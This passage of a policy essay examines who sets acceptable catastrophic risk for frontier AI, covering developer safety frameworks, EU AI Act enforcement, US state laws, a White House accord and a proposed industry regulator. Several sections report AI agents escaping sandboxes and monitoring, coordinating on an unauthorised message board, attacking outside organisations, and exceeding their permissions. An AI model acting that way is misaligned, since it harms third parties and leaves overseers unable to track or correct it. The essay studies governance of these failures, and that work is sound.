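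METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, so their motive came from OpenAI's test.

OpenAI had warned of something like this in its 2025 framework. It wrote that a strong hacking model able to work alone for long periods might get past sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring, which could compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate "all other risks". Yet fifteen months later, OpenAI learned of the attack after its victim did.

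On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that the company had set up wrongly. The tests dated back to April, so the public learned of the breaches up to about three months after they happened, though Anthropic may have noticed them before it announced them. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that a harmful software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. OpenAI had traced its own agents ten days before the disclosure, which may have prompted Anthropic to look. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

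The damage was tiny compared with the catastrophes that the frameworks address, and public testers can't claim a better record of containment, since the British institute's tests also went wrong that summer. Still, the incidents weaken the developers' estimates in a way that outsiders can't easily check, because a company can't calculate how often its safeguards fail unless it notices the failures. If a company notices one escape in 1,000 tests but misses three-quarters of all escapes, the true rate is four in 1,000, and every risk estimate that depends on the lower figure is wrong by the same factor. The company can't detect this error from its own count.

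### Whether developers have stopped themselves

Developers have held back models, but it is hard to find a case in which a written rule clearly made them do it. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, but none of the four capability thresholds in its policy, either in February or in July, concerns hacking. They cover known biological and chemical weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Anthropic acted on a limit it had not published, so nobody could have held it to that limit if it had decided to release the model.

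OpenAI's published 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of hacking ability until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for Astra. It has said elsewhere that it has treated being unable to rule out a level as reaching it. It paused some training and some work on Astra that month, and by 18 August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

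On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. Two days later it began offering Astra to selected customers, while reserving the most powerful hacking tools for a small group. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. The safeguards may have been good enough, but OpenAI decided what the Critical standard required and whether Astra met it, 27 days after first suspecting that the rule applied and while it was revising the rules.

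On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported, and Reuters relayed, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within the scope of its permissions in internal tests. The developers' argument requires that a company be able to withhold a finished, more advanced model because of its own test results, and OpenAI did so here.

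It is less clear that OpenAI was enforcing its framework. The framework requires a report on safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) for any model with High or Critical capabilities, so withholding a model that exceeds its permissions fits the policy. But the 2025 version sets no rate of unauthorised actions that would bar a release. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The Next Web reported that in the British institute's simulations with the cyber filters off, GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still sold GPT-6 Astra, and it has published no figure that would explain why it could sell that model and not the next one.

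Outside pressure may also have influenced the decision, since Axios had noted in August that the escapes were bringing the laboratories more scrutiny. Shelving a release still leaves the model on the company's computers, and the model that attacked Hugging Face had not been released either.

### The developers' reply

Developers can reply that they handled the failures as a responsible industry should. OpenAI published its account of the July attack on the same day as independent reports by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group. Boeing, by contrast, withheld the simulator test that showed how badly a pilot might respond to its software. OpenAI also changed its practice. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the attack had added urgency to its work on monitoring and containment, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls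 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that it was tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems.

OpenAI deserves some credit for its response, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. The new controls failed on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI stopped the run and reported the episode within the week, so it seems to have become better at noticing escapes but not yet good at preventing them.

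Invited investigators also see only what a company chooses to show them, usually after something has gone wrong. GovAI welcomed Anthropic's new Risk Reports and roadmaps as a gain in transparency but noted that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

### Where developers are better placed

Developers are better placed than public bodies to find out what a model can do and to build safeguards into it. They are no better placed to estimate who might misuse it, since governments hold intelligence on people who are trying to make weapons. They are also poorly placed to certify that their own containment works, because they profit from a favourable answer and because, as in July, they may not know when it has failed. An outside tester with permanent access would improve those estimates even if its staff knew less about the model.

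Companies with similar technical knowledge have reached different answers about how much risk is acceptable, which suggests that technical knowledge does not settle the question. One company focuses on thousands of casualties, another on threats to human existence, and a third sets limits on test scores. A young field might produce such variety anyway, and experts on nuclear power also disagreed about acceptable risk. But despite their expertise, the five developers have so far not agreed on a tolerance, and none has published a probability of catastrophe it would accept.

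Developers can enforce a limit faster than anyone else because they can stop a training run as soon as they notice a problem, while an agency would first have to hear about it. They are less reliable when stopping is expensive, since they can rewrite the rule. METR found in December 2025 that eight of the twelve companies with published frameworks had set conditions for halting development; xAI was not one of the eight. The developers' argument would leave the choice to careless companies as well as careful ones, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, for which the Future of Life Institute found no published framework.

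## What legal authority public bodies have

Public bodies have begun to acquire the authority that the developers say is missing. Since 2 August 2026, European officials have been able to demand that DeepSeek, which has published no safety framework, explain how it manages the risks of any advanced model it sells in the European Union. This power is modest, though. To set a risk tolerance, a public body must be able to decide for itself that a developer has accepted too much risk, and then make the developer reduce that risk or withdraw the model.

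### Europe's power to overrule a developer

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) summarises the Office's powers, which include demanding documents and other information. Article 92 of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, also lets the Office evaluate a model if a company's answers were insufficient or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk themselves.

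The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a company add safeguards if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. The Commission may also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, it can open a "structured dialogue", in which the company may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

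A company that refuses a request from the Commission risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company the maximum is about eleven days' sales, so it might prefer paying the fine to holding back a profitable model for a month. Losing the European market would hurt more, and McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission can impose that too.

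The Commission may decide that a developer's accepted risk is too high, but the Act does not define how high that is. The phrase "serious and substantiated" describes how good the evidence must be, not how large the risk must be. In the invented example of a model expected to cause a hundred extra deaths a year, officials could be certain of that number and still have no legal limit to compare it with. They would have to choose a tolerance while judging the case, much as American nuclear engineers did when they decided what counted as "undue risk".

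### Who writes Europe's acceptance criteria

Companies can show that they meet the Act's duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. As the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways, and Meta declined to sign the Code. The chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would cover five to fifteen companies.

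Under that chapter, which is reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each signatory identifies the systemic risks of its model, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It may develop, sell or use the model only if they are. Otherwise it must add safeguards or hold the model back, and then repeat the assessment.

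The company also writes the criteria for "acceptable". For each risk it defines tiers, which must be measurable and stated in terms of the model's capabilities, and which it may supplement with estimates of the risk. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. The company must explain why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss capabilities and users can get around safeguards.

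This is a capability threshold with additional documentation requirements. A signatory may describe a risk with a word such as "moderate", and the chapter sets no maximum for deaths or damage. A careless company could set its top tier so high that none of its models would reach it for years, and still meet the requirement to have one tier that its models have not yet reached.

The AI Office does not approve the criteria before a company uses them, but it does see them. A signatory must send the Office its full, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. Before a release, it must also send a report that justifies accepting the risks and states the conditions under which that justification would fail. Because the chapter requires tiers to be "appropriate" and the framework to be "state-of-the-art", officials who find a tier too loose can argue that the company has not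 followed the Code. They can also evaluate the model themselves under Article 92, without relying on the company's criteria.

Europe's arrangement therefore resembles the broad principles and close monitoring that Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommended in 2024. Its weakness is that a company can sell an AI model in Europe until the Commission has gathered enough evidence to object, whereas a nuclear plant cannot run until a regulator licenses it. If the Office takes six months to build a case, the public bears the risk throughout, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

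### Europe's staff and its first cases

The drafters of the safety chapter warned in 2025 that the AI Office was too small. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also thought that nobody at the Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development, because its staff were always meeting urgent deadlines. They cited Britain's institute, which had no law to enforce, as the model for recruitment because it approached specialists in person, paid them unusually well for government work and hired them quickly.

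As enforcement began, the Commission added 38 people, McNeil reported. It also appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as lead scientific adviser and set up a panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. But in mid-September, six weeks after it gained the power to evaluate models, the Commission was still building secure environments to test them in, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Europe gave its regulator authority before it had much expertise, whereas Britain built expertise first.

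Earlier in 2026 the Commission could see a model only if its developer agreed, and Anthropic had not given EU institutions access to Mythos. A spokesman said that once its new legal powers took effect, the Commission would make sure it received access if it needed it, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Commission can now fine a company that refuses access for an evaluation, whereas the British institute still has to ask developers for access.

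The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to the 29th.) It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

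In October, Commission officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's escapes and the attacks on outside organisations. On 6 November they sent more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had been reporting incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) has the fullest account. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked whether newer models were becoming harder to monitor.

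On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reported that the procedural rules for fining model providers were still in draft in October.

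These cases may show how far the Commission's authority reaches. The AI Act exempts research, and OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If that argument fails, the Commission will have authority over the risk of selling a model but little over the risk of building one. Even if it succeeds, the Commission, like the British Parliament, cannot stop a company from training a model in California.

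### American states hold developers to their own limits

Three states have passed the laws that bear most directly on catastrophic risk. None of them fixes an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

| Law | Who sets the tolerance | What the state can act on | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Missing or false documents, unreported incidents, breaches of the developer's own framework | January 2026 |
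| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | Much the same, with faster reporting of incidents | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | Also requires a yearly independent audit of compliance | Audits from 2028 |

SB 53 defines the catastrophes it is meant to prevent but leaves each large developer to write the thresholds for deciding when a model could cause one. The developer must publish a framework containing those thresholds and follow it. If it doesn't, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than an hour's revenue for a company that sells $10 billion a year. A developer may loosen its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

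If one company promises to keep the expected deaths from its model below 25 a year and lets them reach 100, California can penalise it. If another promises to keep them below 500 and stays at 400, California has no case against it, although its model is four times as dangerous. A law that enforces companies' own promises therefore gives lawyers a reason to recommend weak, vague promises. It still improves on a voluntary framework, because a company can no longer ignore its published limit without legal risk, and legislators can see which limits companies are willing to publish.

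New York came closer to setting a tolerance. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which included the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, according to National Law Review. The wording resembled California's vetoed SB 1047. The New York bill would have let the state argue in court that a developer had accepted too much risk, even if the developer's own framework permitted it.

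Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the final law dropped both the ban and a requirement for a yearly independent audit. The remaining requirements mostly concern disclosure. Developers must publish a report with each new model and must not make false or misleading statements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers' frameworks must also cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. This is a gain because the summer's escapes happened inside companies.

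New York also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. This office might eventually gain the staff and experience that Anthropic said California's Frontier Model Division would lack. But it could hardly use its rules to restore a ban that the legislature had just removed, so for now it can only hold developers to their disclosures.

Illinois brought back the audits that New York dropped. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes them as compliance audits, which check whether a company did what it was supposed to do. An auditor could find that a developer had skipped a test it promised to run, but would have no legal basis for reporting that the developer's risk limit was too loose.

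Two more California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern the people who assess AI systems. SB 813 would have the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. To get a licence, an organisation would need a plan for reducing risks to an acceptable level, so a private body would propose the risk tolerance and the attorney general would approve or reject it. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. This could make audits more trustworthy, but whoever wrote the standard that the auditors apply would still set the tolerance.

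### The White House accord

At the federal level, the Trump administration has relied mainly on promises from companies. The one-page accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 describes four layers of control, according to National Law Review. Under the accord, each company monitors its models during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

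The accord imposes no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The companies choose and pay their auditors, and they need not publish the results. On 3 December officials met the signatories and agreed some dates, which CNA (2026) listed:

- by 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an auditor and announces how it will introduce the controls
- by 31 January 2027, the companies have minimum internal standards in place
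- by the same day, each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

These dates make the accord easier to check, because by February outsiders should be able to ask each company who its auditor is. The auditors will assess whether a company's controls work as the company intended, but nobody outside the company has to judge whether the level of risk it intended is acceptable.

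A company's voluntary public promises can have legal force. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, says the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might punish a company that publicly promised "robust" controls and did not have them. But it adds that nobody has defined "robust" or decided which agency would judge. The FTC could probably act against a company that hired no auditor, but would find it much harder to act against one whose auditor was too lenient.

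### Power without rules

In June 2026 the federal government overruled Anthropic by imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from using its best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials also got OpenAI to make significant changes before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies said the government's response was excessive for the safety problems it had identified, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

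The Cato Institute objects that the executive can call a model too dangerous and have it withdrawn without meeting any threshold, publishing its reasons or offering an appeal, and that a president could use this power to punish a company whose models he found too "woke". Emil Michael, vice chair of the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, has said that it would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

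President Trump announced the Force on 4 October, days after the accord (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to lead it. Congress has given the Force no powers of its own, so it has to rely on existing agencies' powers and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

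Cato slightly overstates the point, because export controls do rest on a 2018 statute. But that statute exempts most decisions from ordinary court review and contains no test for how much catastrophic risk an AI model may pose, so in practice a company has little to appeal to.

If Cato is right about the rest, the developers' argument misdescribes the American problem. The government has authority, at least over models that companies offer to foreigners, and it used that authority within weeks of becoming alarmed. But it has no published risk tolerance from which others could predict when it will act. Developers might benefit from one. If the law set a limit of 150 expected deaths a year, a company that could show its model would cause 100 could challenge a ban in court. Without a limit, the company can only negotiate, and the public cannot tell whether officials stopped a dangerous model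 or gave in too early.

### Borrowing the industry's expertise

The improvised controls made companies and officials look for something more predictable. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body for frontier AI. Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. Both use the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that makes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a public regulator, the SEC. The brokerage firms it oversees fund it, and it can fine or expel them.

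Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that it would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both praised the plan.

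Supporters of an industry-funded body say it would ease the shortage of experts in government because it could pay market wages, which federal salary rules prevent agencies from doing. If five developers each paid $40 million a year, an invented figure, the body would have twenty times the budget of the federal testing centre. Supporters concede that industry might capture it, but *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that companies already shape policy through private lobbying, and that a formal body would at least give the government and outsiders a place in the process. *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, adds that frontier AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking.

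Compulsory membership would also help with the problem Anthropic cites when it declines to pause alone, which is that a careless rival could gain an advantage. The rules would bind every member, so at least American rivals could not gain by ignoring them.

The Council on Foreign Relations article, by two former government AI officials and a colleague, is sympathetic to the idea but lists several difficulties. Companies currently decide what testers may see. The body would hold secrets from every frontier developer, making it a prime target for spies. The science of testing is unsettled. The article also compares industry funding to banks paying the agencies that rated their bonds, a conflict of interest that came to light in the 2008 financial crisis. That comparison fits the White House accord better, because companies choose their own auditors under the accord, whereas brokers cannot replace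 FINRA with a more lenient regulator.

The article proposes dividing the work. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but only money from outside the industry should support the people who define "safe". The industry's expertise would still be used to estimate risk, but the industry would no longer judge which risks are acceptable.

FINRA's own record is mixed. In 2009 a committee reviewed how its examiners had missed Allen Stanford's fraud, which cost investors about $7 billion, and found that staff had received several credible warnings years earlier. Stanford's brokerage was a FINRA member, and industry expertise did not make the examiners suspicious enough. Investors can sometimes recover part of their losses, but victims of a pandemic would have no such remedy.

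### What the Constitution requires of a private regulator

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law agrees with much of what the developers say about government. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he argues that officials have limited AI expertise, that regulatory processes are too slow or arbitrary, and that current institutions are poorly suited to funding AI safety science. He adds that other countries might accept an independent evaluator more readily than one run by the US government. He calls this "a serious argument" for giving private experts substantial regulatory authority, but an incomplete one, because audited self-regulation has repeatedly failed in known ways and faces constitutional barriers.

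Congress may not hand government power to a private body that no public agency controls. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for the rest. Four years later it upheld a new scheme in which producers proposed prices and a public commission made the final decision. Courts still apply that distinction. In 2022 an appeals court ruled against the private authority that regulates horse racing because the FTC had too little control over its rules, and Congress responded by letting the FTC change them. In 2024 another appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

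An AI version of FINRA could test models, propose limits and punish members, but a public agency would need the power to reject those limits. The agency would have to know enough to use that power, and the SEC, which oversees FINRA, has no particular knowledge of pathogens or hacking. Delegation would reduce the expertise the state needs, because it would have to recognise a bad proposal but not design the tests. The state would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

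Public control also tends to grow. The Cato Institute describes how the SEC gradually took over more of FINRA's decisions, until the SEC increasingly determined the rules and FINRA did much of the daily work. Cato considers part of this change justified and is wary of the rest. The history is encouraging for anyone who wants developers' control to be provisional, because an industry body gradually passed power to a public one, though this took decades in finance.

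### Congress after the midterm elections

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed bills on compulsory audits, incident reports, tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam. The Democrats owe their new majorities partly to voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* article.

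The bills differ over who would judge the risk. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would define catastrophic risk in federal law. A July text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), excludes harm from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore could not excuse its model by pointing to a rival's, which Meta's framework allows. Companies now decide for themselves whether rivals' models count towards the baseline, and this clause would decide it by law.

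Senator Maria Cantwell's plan, published in October, would go further. MeriTalk reported that NIST would write risk-based standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, and that independent auditors would verify that developers met them before releasing covered models. To write such standards, NIST would almost certainly have to decide how much risk to allow. Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee until 2025, could lead it again in January. The House bill that would make developers generally follow the National Security Agency's recommendations would also let a public body overrule a company. But if the agency kept its reasons classified, this arrangement would have the same fault that Cato finds in export controls.

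Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The accord he signed in September says only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. The six companies should have their minimum standards in place by the end of January. Legislators could then use those standards as a first draft of a law or cite them as a reason to wait.
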